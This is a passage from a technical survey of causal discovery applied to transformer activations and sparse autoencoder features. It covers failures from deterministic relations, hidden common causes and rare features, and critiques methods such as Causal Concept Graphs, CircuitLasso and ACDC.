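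Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, show the same failure on US census data. They took age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income from 3,000 records. Adjusted income is annual income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two incomes to each other but not to age, sex or occupation.

Regressing g on all earlier features avoids this result because g keeps at least one predictor. But if f2 equals f, a coefficient of 2 on f, 2 on f2, or 1 on each fits the data equally well. The lasso penalty is also the same for all three, so the choice of parent is arbitrary.

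### Near-copies and the number of prompts

Features in neighbouring layers will rarely match perfectly, because the layer 6 blocks add to the stream and the layer 6 encoder picks up some of what they add. Let f have variance 1, and let

f2 = f + s·e

g = 2·f2 + u

where e and u are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. With f held fixed, f2 varies only by s·e, and g varies by 2s·e + u. The partial correlation of g and f2 given f is the correlation between these two remainders:

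2s / √(4s² + 1)

| s | Correlation of f and f2 | Partial correlation of g and f2 given f | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.196 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.020 | about 9,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999995 | 0.002 | about 960,000 |

The last column gives the number of prompts at which a partial correlation of this size just reaches the threshold of a 5% test. With that many prompts, PC still deletes the real edge about half the time. Keeping the edge 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many. Regression needs the same number of prompts to distinguish f2 from f as a predictor.

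The plain correlation between g and f2 is about 0.9 in all three rows. A strongly correlated pair with no path between them in the finished graph is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check for.

For every s above zero, faithfulness holds and a large enough sample will reveal the edge, but no single sample size is enough for every s. This is an instance of a general result from 2003 by Robins and colleagues that under the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone, no discovery procedure is uniformly consistent, which means that no sample size can guarantee a small error whatever the true graph is. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) discuss this result in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*.

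Near-copies also reinforce PC's existing bias toward graphs with too few edges, which *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) notes in both PC and FCI. Both algorithms delete an edge whenever a test fails to find a dependence, even if the dependence exists and the test was too weak to detect it.

### Remedies for deterministic relations

The simplest remedy is to leave out f2. The graph then has f → g, which is correct as long as the reader doesn't take it to mean that the influence bypasses layer 6. Yang, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, trace this approach to Scheines and colleagues in 1996 and review several that keep all the variables:

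- Luo (2006) added rules to the independence tests that detect deterministic relations.
- Lemeire and colleagues (2012) tested whether two variables carry the same information about a third, as f and f2 do about g. This also covers cases where neither of the two determines the other.
- Mabrouk and colleagues (2014) detected determinism through conditional entropy and combined the tests with a greedy search.

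Yang and colleagues object that these methods leave some edge directions undetermined and don't allow for hidden common causes. For network features, layer order determines those directions, but the methods still don't allow for hidden common causes.

Li and colleagues look for the sparsest graph instead. They start from the observation that an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph doesn't need faithfulness, as long as the sparsest graphs consistent with the data all belong to one equivalence class. Such a search would never leave g isolated, because a graph without edges to g would wrongly imply that g is independent of f and f2.

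However, the copy example has no unique sparsest solution. The graphs f → f2 → g and f2 ← f → g both have two edges and are consistent with the data, but their skeletons differ. Layer order doesn't distinguish them, because every arrow in both graphs runs forward.

The identifiability theorem in the same paper also excludes this case. It covers a variable outside a deterministic group of n variables only if that variable has fewer than n − 1 parents in the group. For a pair of copies, this means g can't have a parent in the pair. In a group of three, such as two features and their sum, g can have one.

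Exhaustive search is slow, so Li and colleagues restrict it to part of the graph. Their algorithm, DGES, first finds the groups of deterministically related variables, then runs a modified greedy search over all the variables, and finally searches exhaustively among the deterministic variables and their neighbours. On the census data, it connected annual income to occupation, and adjusted income to age and sex. That is much better than no connection, but the two incomes contain the same information, so the data provide no reason to prefer this division over any other.

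DGES also needs a change to the score. The Bayesian information criterion for Gaussian data includes the logarithm of the variance left over after prediction. When a feature is an exact function of its parents, this variance is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to the variance. Other score-based searches, such as TGES, would probably need the same correction when run on network features. The larger of the two real datasets on which Li and colleagues test DGES has 32 variables, far fewer than the number of features in an SAE.

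Another option is to group near-copies into one node. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) considers climate data, where measurements at neighbouring grid points are almost identical. Faithfulness can fail among individual measurements and still hold among regions. Grouping f with f2 would keep the edge to g without specifying which of the two g depends on. But the group would span layers 5 and 6, so, like a crosscoder feature, it could have arrows both from and to another layer 6 feature.

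### Causes missing from the data

Missing variables add false edges, unlike determinism, which removes real ones. If a layer 4 feature that was not selected drives two layer 6 features, PC leaves an edge between them. Forbidding edges within a tier removes that edge, but the two features are still dependent in the data, so the graph wrongly implies that they are independent given their measured causes.

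If the two features come from different layers, the ban doesn't apply. Let x be in layer 5 and y in layer 7, with x = u + e₁ and y = u + e₂, where u and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Changing x has no effect on y, but their correlation is 0.5, and the layer order orients the resulting edge as x → y. Regressing y on x also gives a coefficient of 0.5, so an analyst would wrongly expect y to rise by half a unit for every unit added to x.

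SAE reconstruction error acts like an unselected feature present at many layers. Suppose the residual stream carries a signal u through layers 5 to 12, and none of the SAEs at those layers represents it. The encoder direction of a layer 5 latent x overlaps slightly with u, and a layer 13 latent y responds to u. No set of measured latents from the layers in between fully captures u, so the finished graph contains an edge x → y that skips seven layers.

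An edge that skips layers can also reflect a real influence that bypasses the measured features in between. The two cases can look alike in the data but imply opposite results when a researcher changes the earlier feature.

Measuring more features helps slowly. If k other measured features each equal u plus their own independent noise of variance 1, the partial correlation between x and y given all of them is

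1 / (k + 2)

With eight such features it is still 0.1, which a 5% test begins to detect with about 400 prompts. A larger sample eventually recovers the edge that a near-copy hides, but it makes every false edge from a hidden cause look more certain.

Adding the reconstruction errors as variables brings back the determinism problem when a test conditions on all of a layer's latents and its error term, because together they give the layer's complete activation vector. A graph over features therefore has to leave out enough of the earlier state that later features still vary after conditioning, and whatever it leaves out can be a hidden common cause.

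### What FCI can mark

Because FCI allows for hidden common causes, its graphs have more kinds of edges than PC's. Andrews, Spirtes and Cooper (2020), in *On the Completeness of Causal Discovery in the Presence of Latent Confounding*, explain how to read them:

- X → Y means that X causes Y, directly or through other variables. The two may also have a hidden common cause.
- X ↔ Y means that neither causes the other and that a hidden common cause connects them.
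- X ∘→ Y means that Y doesn't cause X, and that either of the other two edges is possible.

If feature x is in an earlier layer than feature y, layer order puts an arrowhead at y on any edge between them. This settles the edge's direction in PC's graph, but in FCI's graph it gives only x ∘→ y, and the mark at x has to come from the data.

A third feature can supply it. Let w be a layer 4 feature that acts on x in layer 5 and has no other connection to y in layer 7. There are three possibilities:

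1. If x and y only share a hidden cause, w and y are independent but become dependent given x. That makes x a collider, so the edge also has an arrowhead at x, and the result is x ↔ y.
2. If x causes y and they share no hidden cause, w and y are dependent, and conditioning on x separates them. FCI then draws x → y.
3. If x causes y and they also share a hidden cause, no conditioning set separates w from y. FCI adds an edge between w and y, and the mark at x stays open.

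Here w is what economists and epidemiologists call an instrumental variable, a known cause of x that can affect y only through x. Such a variable may be hard to find in a transformer, because blocks add their outputs to a shared residual stream and w is likely to affect y by routes that bypass x.

Because the wiring rules out influence within a layer, any edge between two features of the same layer must be ↔ in FCI's graph. An analyst should therefore mark these edges ↔ rather than forbid them, since they show where the selected features are missing a common cause. Tiers can't encode this, but *Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) lets the analyst specify individual edge marks. In its four-variable example, knowing that C doesn't cause B reduces the number of possible graphs from 35 to 13 and determines two further edges, A → D and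 C → D.

Andrews and colleagues prove that FCI with tiers is sound and complete, meaning that its graph contains no wrong marks and includes every mark that the tests and tiers determine. But their definition of tiered knowledge requires that whenever two features in different tiers share an edge, the earlier one causes the later one. In their time-series example, the theorem applies if a hidden cause acts only within one time step. It doesn't apply if the hidden cause at step 1 influences the one at step 2, because a variable from step 1 can then share an edge with one from step 2 without causing it. An SAE error that persists through several layers creates the same pattern, so the completeness result doesn't apply to most graphs over SAE latents.

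A correct tier order still never makes FCI exclude the true graph, which is the weaker guarantee from Bang and Didelez's 2025 paper. Venkateswaran and Perković add orientation rules that are also sound. They prove the rules complete only in certain settings, but they found no case in their simulations where the rules missed an orientation. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a particular graph is fully oriented.

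All these results assume correct independence tests and faithfulness among the measured features. FCI deletes edges for the same reason as PC, so it also removes the edge between g and f2.

### Tests on features that are usually zero

The earlier pair of unrelated latents, each active on 100 of 100,000 prompts, shows how a standard test can fail. The two have a 9.5% chance of being active together on at least one prompt. If the analyst records only whether each latent is on or off, a single shared prompt gives a correlation of only 0.009, but with 100,000 prompts a standard correlation test gives it a p-value of about 0.004.

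A test that should be wrong 1% of the time is therefore wrong 9.5% of the time. If all 520 latents in the earlier 26-layer example were this rare and unrelated, about 12,400 of the 130,000 pairs in different layers would test as dependent, instead of 1,300. Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on the approximation that fails here, so it would avoid most of these errors.

No independence test can make up for how little information the sample contains about suppression between rare latents. If one latent always switches the other off, no prompt has both active, which is also the most likely result for unrelated latents. The correlation is then −0.001, and a 5% test would need about 3.8 million prompts to detect it. For this reason alone, most graphs will be missing inhibitory edges between rare features.

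Partial correlation can also miss dependence when a variable is on-off. Günther and colleagues point out that if one variable has only two values, the test just compares the mean of the other variable between the two groups. The test would miss an earlier latent that makes a later one more variable without changing its mean.

Zeros also make conditioning on a latent less effective. Suppose a signal u in the residual stream follows a standard normal distribution, and an SAE latent is zero unless u is above 2.33, which happens on 1% of prompts. On the other 99%, where the latent is zero, u still has 94% of its variance. If two other features depend on u, conditioning on this latent hardly reduces the dependence between them, so PC keeps a false edge even though the analyst has measured their common cause. The problem disappears if u is absent whenever the latent is zero. SAE training assumes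 something close to this, but feature absorption shows that a latent can be off while its concept is present.

### The choice of prompts

The same network can produce different graphs for different prompt sets. A template with two possible names and two possible objects has only four distinct versions, so running it 10,000 times adds no information. One feature for the name and one for the object together determine every other feature exactly, however many features the network has.

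Mixing sources in a dataset creates hidden common causes. Suppose two latents are each active on 20% of programming prompts, independently of each other, and never on news articles. If half the dataset is programming prompts and half is news articles, each latent is active on 10% of examples and both are active on 2%, twice the 1% expected under independence. Their correlation is 0.11, although neither influences the other and they are independent within each source.

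Günther and colleagues handle such cases with variables that record which dataset each observation comes from. Conditioning on these variables amounts to subtracting each dataset's average, which removes the correlation in this example. This method works badly with many small datasets. In their simulations with 10 observations per dataset, errors remained no matter how many datasets they added. The variables also determine anything that is constant within a dataset, such as its language, so an analyst can't condition on them when testing the effect of language.

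Filtering prompts by the model's output is riskier. Suppose two independent features are each active on half of the prompts, and the model answers correctly when at least one of them is active. Among the correctly answered prompts, each feature is active on two thirds and both are active on one third, so their correlation is −0.5. If the features come from different layers, the discovery algorithm will use the layer order to draw an arrow from the earlier feature to the later one. Andrews et al. and Venkateswaran and Perković both assume that the data contain no such selection.

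An analyst often has to select prompts, because a random sample contains too few on which a rare feature is active. Layer order helps the analyst choose which features to select on. Oversampling prompts on which an earlier feature is active doesn't change how a later feature depends on its predictors, as long as the earlier feature is one of those predictors. Oversampling on the later feature does change this relationship, and can create dependences between the later feature's causes.

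## Discovery algorithms applied to network activations

Researchers have fitted causal graphs to network activations since at least 2018, when Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg published *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of an image classifier to extract concepts a person could recognise. They then fitted a Bayesian causal model over these concepts (a DAG with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents) and used it to find the concepts that most influenced the classification. Later studies differ in which variables they use and how they check the graph, and most do not use layer order.

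### Graphs over the tokens of one input

In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) use tokens rather than features as variables. Their method produces a separate graph for each input, such as a film review, from a single forward pass on that input.

Discovery algorithms normally need many samples to estimate correlations. Rohekar and colleagues instead compute the correlations from the attention matrix A of the last attention layer. Row i of A contains the weights the layer uses to mix information from all tokens into token i. The layer's output is Z = AV, where V holds a vector of values for each token. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the outputs have the covariance matrix AAᵀ. ICD, an algorithm related to FCI, uses partial correlations from this matrix to build a graph that allows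 for hidden common causes.

Layer order has no role here, because all the variables come from the last layer. Token order doesn't help either, since the experiments use BERT-type models, whose attention runs in both directions.

Rohekar and colleagues assume that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated, which is doubtful. They justify the assumption with the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes the distribution of sums and doesn't imply that different tokens are uncorrelated. Two occurrences of the same word, for example, can have very similar values.

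Faithfulness is also a problem. The method treats A as the matrix (I − G)⁻¹Λ of a linear causal model X = GX + ΛU, where G holds the effects of tokens on each other, U is independent noise and Λ scales it. Suppose token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 attends equally to tokens 2 and 3. Solving for G and Λ gives

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + 0.5U₂

X₃ = X₂ − 0.5X₁ + 0.5U₃

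Token 1 affects token 3 by +0.5 through token 2 and by −0.5 directly, so the effects cancel. The algorithm finds tokens 1 and 3 independent, deletes the edge between them, and marks token 2 as a collider. Its graph then excludes any influence of token 2 on token 3, even though half of token 3's output comes from token 2's values. The same cancellation occurs whenever token 3 attends to token 2 but not token 1, and token 2 attends to token 1.

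Rohekar and colleagues test the graphs by using them to search for a small set of tokens that explains a prediction, meaning that masking those tokens changes the prediction. For film reviews of 60 tokens, the sets contained 3.53 tokens on average, compared with 6.41 and 13.14 for two methods that use attention weights directly. For reviews of 20 tokens, the average was 2.82, compared with 3.62 and 5.52. Because masking intervenes on the model's input, these results are evidence that the graphs help to select influential tokens, but not that any particular edge is correct.

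### Sixty-four features from one layer

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* is closer to the kind of graph an analyst of SAE features would want. The researchers took 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA) and ran them through GPT-2 Medium. They averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all tokens and trained a Top-k SAE with 256 latents, 13 of which are active on each question. They kept the 64 latents that were active most often and fitted a weight matrix W for each dataset by minimising

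‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

Each row of C is a question and each column a latent, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from latent i to latent j. The first term measures how badly the parents of each latent predict it, and the second favours sparse graphs. The third term penalises cycles:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

W∘W contains the squared weights. The trace of its exponential adds up the products of these squares around every closed path, so h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. The researchers call their method DAGMA-style, but DAGMA's penalty uses a log-determinant, and this formula is the penalty from NOTEARS, an older algorithm.

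The resulting graphs have 226, 260 and 234 edges. All 64 latents come from layer 12, which puts them in the same tier, so layer order can't orient any of the edges. If the edges represent influence inside GPT-2, all 720 are wrong, because latents in the same layer can't influence each other. The edges could still describe relations in the questions.

Without an order, the units of the latents can determine which way an arrow points. Suppose latents A and B have mean zero, variances 1 and 4, and a correlation of 0.5. With A → B, nothing predicts A, so its full variance of 1 is error. A explains a quarter of B's variance and leaves 3, for a total error of 4. With B → A, the error is 4 for B and 0.75 for A, for a total of 4.75, so the algorithm chooses A → B.

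Dividing all of B's values by 4 reduces its variance to 0.25. The error is then 1 + 0.1875 = 1.1875 for A → B and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for B → A, so the arrow reverses. The sparsity penalty, with λ₁ = 0.02, is too small to change either result. The units of an SAE latent are a convention, so the direction of such an arrow can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Layer order would prevent this for latents from different layers, because it would determine the direction instead of the error term.

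The graphs may also contain cycles. The final values of h are between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which the researchers describe as effectively zero. But two latents with arrows of weight 0.15 in both directions add only 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.0005 to h. The evaluation counts any weight above 0.01 as an edge, so the graphs could include a two-way connection 15 times as strong as that threshold.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

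The main evidence for these graphs is the Causal Fidelity Score, which compares the effects of interventions on latents chosen with the graph and on random latents. For latent i, let Dᵢ be the set of latents j with Wᵢⱼ > 0.01. The effect of deleting latent i is

Δᵢ = (1/|Dᵢ|) Σⱼ ‖[CW]ⱼ with cᵢ = 0 − [CW]ⱼ‖₁

where the sum runs over Dᵢ. The matrix CW contains the fitted linear model's predictions, so the intervention takes place in that model and not in GPT-2. Setting cᵢ to zero changes the prediction for latent j by exactly cᵢWᵢⱼ, and the formula simplifies to

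Δᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖₁ × (average of Wᵢⱼ over Dᵢ)

This is the latent's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. Anyone with C and W can calculate it without another forward pass, and its value doesn't depend on whether deleting the latent would change anything in GPT-2.

The score averages 20 ratios. Each ratio divides the effect of a selected latent by the effect of a random one, with a minimum denominator of 0.001 and a maximum ratio of 10. The methods differ only in how they select latents:

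| Method | Latents selected | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Concept Graphs | most outgoing edges in W | 5.65 |
| "ROME-style" tracing | highest variance | 3.38 |
| SAE only | largest activations | 2.48 |
| Random | random | 1.03 |

ROME is a model-editing method whose original tracing procedure runs a network on corrupted inputs and restores selected activations. The baseline here ranks latents by variance and, as the researchers acknowledge, neither corrupts inputs nor restores activations.

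The comparison is circular because W both selects the latents and supplies their effects. Since Δᵢ is an average, having many outgoing edges does not in itself raise a latent's effect, but the selected latents always have at least one. A random latent may have none, which makes its effect zero and puts the ratio at the cap of 10. The researchers report that this happens often. If half of the random latents had no outgoing edges and the remaining ratios averaged 1.3, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 5.65.

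They call the score a lower bound because of the cap, but without the cap it would depend on the arbitrary minimum denominator. For example, an effect of 0.5 would become 500 with a minimum of 0.001, but 50 with a minimum of 0.01. They suggest improving the comparison by using only random latents that have outgoing edges, which would probably lower the score.

The random baseline is also strange, because it is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 on all three datasets, although their graphs differ. If half of all latents had no outgoing edges, about a quarter of comparisons between two random latents would reach the cap, and those alone would raise the average to 2.5.

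Removing the penalty on cycles reduces the score to about 4.2. The researchers take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. The drop may have a simpler explanation, because a graph without cycles must have at least one latent with no outgoing arrows, and such latents increase the score.

The same 300 questions also serve for both training and evaluation. The reported p-values below 0.0001 come from five random seeds on three datasets, so they indicate that the score is stable, but not that it tests GPT-2. The researchers suggest graphs over several layers as a next step. Layer order could then orient the edges between layers, and an experimenter could check those edges by changing a latent in GPT-2 and measuring latents in later layers.

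### Relations between successive tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, also use one layer, but they keep the token positions separate. They learn the features and the graph together. Let xₜ be the layer's activation vector at token t and zₜ a vector of latents. Their model is

xₜ = g(zₜ)

zₜ,ᵢ = Σ_τ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ,τ zₜ₋τ,ⱼ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ zₜ,ⱼ + εₜ,ᵢ

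where g is linear and the noise terms ε are independent. B holds time-delayed effects, from latents at earlier tokens, and M holds instantaneous effects between latents at the same token. M has to be acyclic. In the vocabulary of tiers, each token position is a tier, B contains the cross-tier edges and M the in-tier edges.

If several conditions hold, the model is identifiable, meaning that the data determine the graph and the latents (up to the latents' order and scale). One condition is that two adjacent latents at the same token must have different sets of time-delayed parents. As in a tiered MPDAG, a parent that only one of them has reveals the direction of the edge between them.

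Another condition is that the latents have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere. This fits poorly with SAE-style latents, which are exactly zero on most tokens, and the experiments on language models use a Top-k filter that creates such zeros.

The simplest synthetic test has three latents. At each token, latent 1 affects latent 2 and latent 2 affects latent 3, both with weight 0.2. Latent 1 also depends on past values of itself and latent 2, while latents 2 and 3 each depend only on their own past values, so the condition on parents holds. After training on about 51 million samples, the estimated B and M closely matched the true matrices. The data came from the same linear model that the method fits, with the Laplace noise that the training objective assumes, so this result confirms that the estimation works when the assumptions are true.

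Song and colleagues also ran synthetic tests with up to 1,024 latents. The recovered latents had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. One earlier method ran out of memory above 200 latents, and another could not scale beyond 16. The correlation does not measure how well edges were recovered.

For a real model, they trained on Pythia-160M activations for 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They had to disable random shuffling in a standard SAE training library because it destroys the token order. With 3,072 latents and delays of up to 20 tokens, the trained model learned a time-delayed relation from nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" to the following nouns, with a coefficient of 0.81. In legal texts, it linked "appeals" to a later "affirmed". The instantaneous relations were weaker, with coefficients such as 0.16 from HTML tags to the content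 of HTML elements and 0.02 from months to full dates.

To evaluate the time-delayed relations, they picked three that were obvious in advance and divided each coefficient by the standard deviation of all entries in the matrix:

| Text | Song and colleagues | SAE with regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

This ratio tends to be higher for non-zero entries in sparse matrices. If one entry in 400 equals 1 and the rest are zero, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so each non-zero entry has a ratio of about 20. A matrix for 3,072 latents would have about 23,600 such entries. The legal result therefore shows that the expected relation is among the stronger ones, but not that the other strong ones are real.

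The directions of the instantaneous relations look suspicious. All eight that the paper lists with a direction run from a higher-numbered latent to a lower-numbered one, while 12 of the 17 time-delayed relations run the other way. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues forced M to be lower-triangular, which allows only one direction between any two latents, determined by their numbering. A similar constraint on the real data would explain the pattern.

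Requiring M to be triangular is harmless in principle, because any acyclic graph has a triangular matrix when its nodes are numbered in the right order, and training can choose the numbering. But gradient descent seems unlikely to find the right order for thousands of latents. Under the paper's equation, a lower-triangular M would also produce arrows from lower-numbered to higher-numbered latents, so the listed causes and effects may be reversed.

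The labels are another weakness. Latent 2592 appears as "decision" and "observance" in court judgments, as a geographical location, and as the words "research", "magazine" and "module". An arrow to or from a latent with so many meanings is hard to interpret as a relation between concepts.

Token order is valid background knowledge here, but it rules out only time-delayed edges from later tokens to earlier ones. The network's wiring rules out the opposite direction, because all the latents come from one layer. Earlier latents also cannot affect later ones indirectly through sampled tokens, because the text comes from the Pile and Pythia did not generate it.

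The edge from "appeals" to "affirmed" therefore cannot mean that one latent acts on the other. Court documents often contain both words, and earlier layers, which the model omits, supply information to both latents. The edge describes the text and how one layer represents it. Song and colleagues claim more than this when they write of "revealing information flow pathways during text generation". To support claims about flow inside the network, they would have to take the time-delayed causes from an earlier layer.

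### NOTEARS over attention heads

Discovery can also use a network's own parts as variables. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, an undated protocol on a website about testing explanations of neural networks, describes this for attention heads and MLP blocks. The aim is to recover a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour. The analyst records each component's activation on a set of prompts and fits W by minimising

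(1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

subject to the condition that W has no cycles. The protocol then compares the result with a known circuit using the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other.

This objective doesn't use layer order. Many of the DAGs it searches are therefore impossible, although the protocol presents searching all DAGs as an advantage over testing a single hypothesis. A model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, has 156 components and 24,180 candidate arrows. Only 11,298 of these are consistent with layer order if heads come before the MLP block and heads in the same layer can't affect each other. Fixing all other entries of W at zero makes the acyclicity condition unnecessary and reduces the problem to one lasso regression per component.

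Without the mask, the objective depends on the units of measurement, as the objective for concept graphs does. If activations are larger in later layers, NOTEARS may point many arrows forward because it tends to treat the higher-variance component as the effect. Agreement with the layer order would then be weak evidence that the method detects causes. The protocol's guide to interpreting scores includes the case where the skeleton is right but the directions are wrong, an error that layer order would rule out.

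The example command uses 40 prompts, fewer than the 156 components in the model above, so the fit would depend heavily on the sparsity penalty. The protocol also doesn't specify how to turn a head's output, which is a vector, into a single number. Its success threshold of fewer than five edits is too generous for small circuits, because an empty graph would pass if the reference had four edges.

The protocol includes no results. It also outlines a version that uses the PC algorithm but marks the script as not yet implemented. Mechanistic Validity recommends treating any discovered graph as a hypothesis and checking it with activation patching.

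### Regression with the layer order built in

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds the layer order into its algorithm, CircuitLasso. The algorithm records activations at a series of locations in the order of computation and uses lasso regression to predict the activations at each location from those at all earlier ones. It fixes at zero every weight from a later location to an earlier one and every weight within a location. With the order known and edges within a tier forbidden, the search reduces to variable selection.

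Yin and colleagues test CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a benchmark with known circuits, using 16 synthetic cases and the indirect object identification task, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They report structural Hamming distances that match those of two gradient-based attribution methods, in a fraction of the running time. CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass.

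This validation is much better than the Causal Fidelity Score because the reference circuits don't come from the fitted model. Yin and colleagues also make modest claims about the edges. They call the regression a surrogate for the network's computation, and they don't rely on identifiability theorems because the assumptions of linearity, independent noise and causal sufficiency hold only approximately in a transformer.

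The sparsity penalty removes weak dependencies from the graph, but an unmeasured common cause can produce a strong one, which the penalty would keep. This weakens the argument that the penalty makes the graph a conservative map of the strongest dependencies.

For SAE features, CircuitLasso instead regresses the features at one location on those at a single earlier location, and repeats this for each pair of locations. This keeps the regressions small, but the edges no longer represent direct effects. If a layer 5 feature acts on a layer 7 feature only through layer 6, regressing layer 7 on layer 5 still produces an edge.

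Restricting the method to neighbouring layers removes that edge but not false edges from shared causes. If a layer 5 feature drives both a layer 6 feature and a layer 7 feature, regressing layer 7 on layer 6 alone produces a false edge between the two, even though the data include their common cause. Layer order lets the analyst condition on all earlier features, but the pairwise version conditions only on the previous layer to save computation.

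The benchmark results also don't measure how much the layer order contributes. CircuitLasso always uses the order, and gradient-based methods follow the computation graph, so none of these methods can produce an arrow from a later layer to an earlier one. No published study appears to have run the same discovery algorithm with and without layer tiers and compared both results with a known circuit.

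InterpBench would suit a study of how layer order affects causal discovery. The study could compare one run that allows all edges, one that forbids edges to earlier layers, and one that also forbids edges within a layer. It would need to count reversed edges separately from missing and extra ones, because the layer order automatically rules out reversals between layers. The order should also reduce extra edges, because without it a regression for an early feature can condition on colliders in later layers.

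## Measuring edges by intervention, gradient and weights

The algorithms discussed so far infer edges from recorded activations. Anyone who can run the network can also change a feature and measure how later features respond. The measured effects follow the layer order because changing a feature leaves features in earlier layers unchanged.

### Total effects and direct effects

Activation patching takes three forward passes, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as a clean run, a corrupt run on a modified prompt, and a patch run that swaps one activation between the two and computes everything after it as usual. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect as

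Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

where a is the original activation, δ is the change to it, and M is the measured quantity as a function of that activation. M is usually a score computed from the output, such as the difference between the logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) of two possible answers. For an edge between SAE features, M is the value of the later feature and δ is a multiple of the earlier feature's decoder direction.

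Δ is a total effect, because the change can reach the measured quantity by any route. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, the total effect of A on C is zero, because the route through B cancels the direct effect of −0.4.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, measure total effects in a transformer that classifies sounds. They give it a recording of rain but replace the output of one MLP block with its output for a vacuum cleaner. Doing this in the first layer raises the vacuum cleaner's logit from 0.002 to 7.753. The same replacement in any one of the first three layers is enough to change the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the first block acts on the output directly or through the other two.

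Path patching separates these cases by changing only what a later component receives from an earlier one and keeping the other routes at their original values. In the cancelling example, B stays fixed and C falls by 0.4.

For SAE features, one forward pass can measure a feature's direct effects on all later ones. After changing the feature, the researcher records the new latent values at the next layer, restores the old values but not the SAE's error term, and repeats this at each later layer. Any influence that travels through the error terms counts as direct. Restoring the error term too would return the whole layer to its original state, so no effect could pass through it.

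### The choice of replacement value

Cirillo and colleagues list three common replacements for an activation: zero, its average over a dataset, and its value on another input. The choice can determine whether an edge appears. Suppose a later feature g equals max(0, a − 2), and the earlier feature a is 3, so g is 1. Setting a to 0 or 2 lowers g by 1, while setting it to 5 raises g by 2. Copying a from another prompt where it is also 3 leaves g unchanged.

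Some replacements also put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces. If a latent is 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, replacing it with its average sets it to 2, a value it never takes. A value copied from another prompt does occur, but perhaps never together with the current values of the other features. The network's response to such a patch may reveal little about how it processes normal inputs.

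Other components can also hide an effect. Consider a feature g that is active whenever at least one of two earlier features is active. On a prompt where both are active, removing either one leaves g unchanged. Patching one feature at a time therefore measures an effect of zero for both, although they are g's only causes. Removing both at once would reveal this, but 600 features give 179,700 pairs to test.

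### Pruning the computation graph with ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses patching to find a circuit. It starts from the network's computation graph, where every edge already runs forward. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks.

The algorithm visits the nodes in reverse topological order, starting at the output, so it reaches a node only after everything that reads from it. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value carried by the edge with the value from the corrupt run. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A node that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so ACDC doesn't need to test its incoming edges.

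Like PC, ACDC deletes edges from a dense graph, and an early deletion affects later tests. If two features can each activate g alone, ACDC deletes the edge it tests first and then keeps the other, because g now depends on it. Testing the edges in the opposite order would give a different graph.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a task in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, drawn from one of four frequency bands or from a mixed control set. Five Pythia models and three runs per condition gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different edges, but edges found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within one band also produced different edges. The absence of an edge from an ACDC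 graph is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks that influence.

Averaging edge scores over prompts can also merge separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's performance. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had therefore combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high scores. A graph built from averaged edge scores can likewise contain a path whose edges are never all in use on the same prompt.

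### Gradients as estimates of patches

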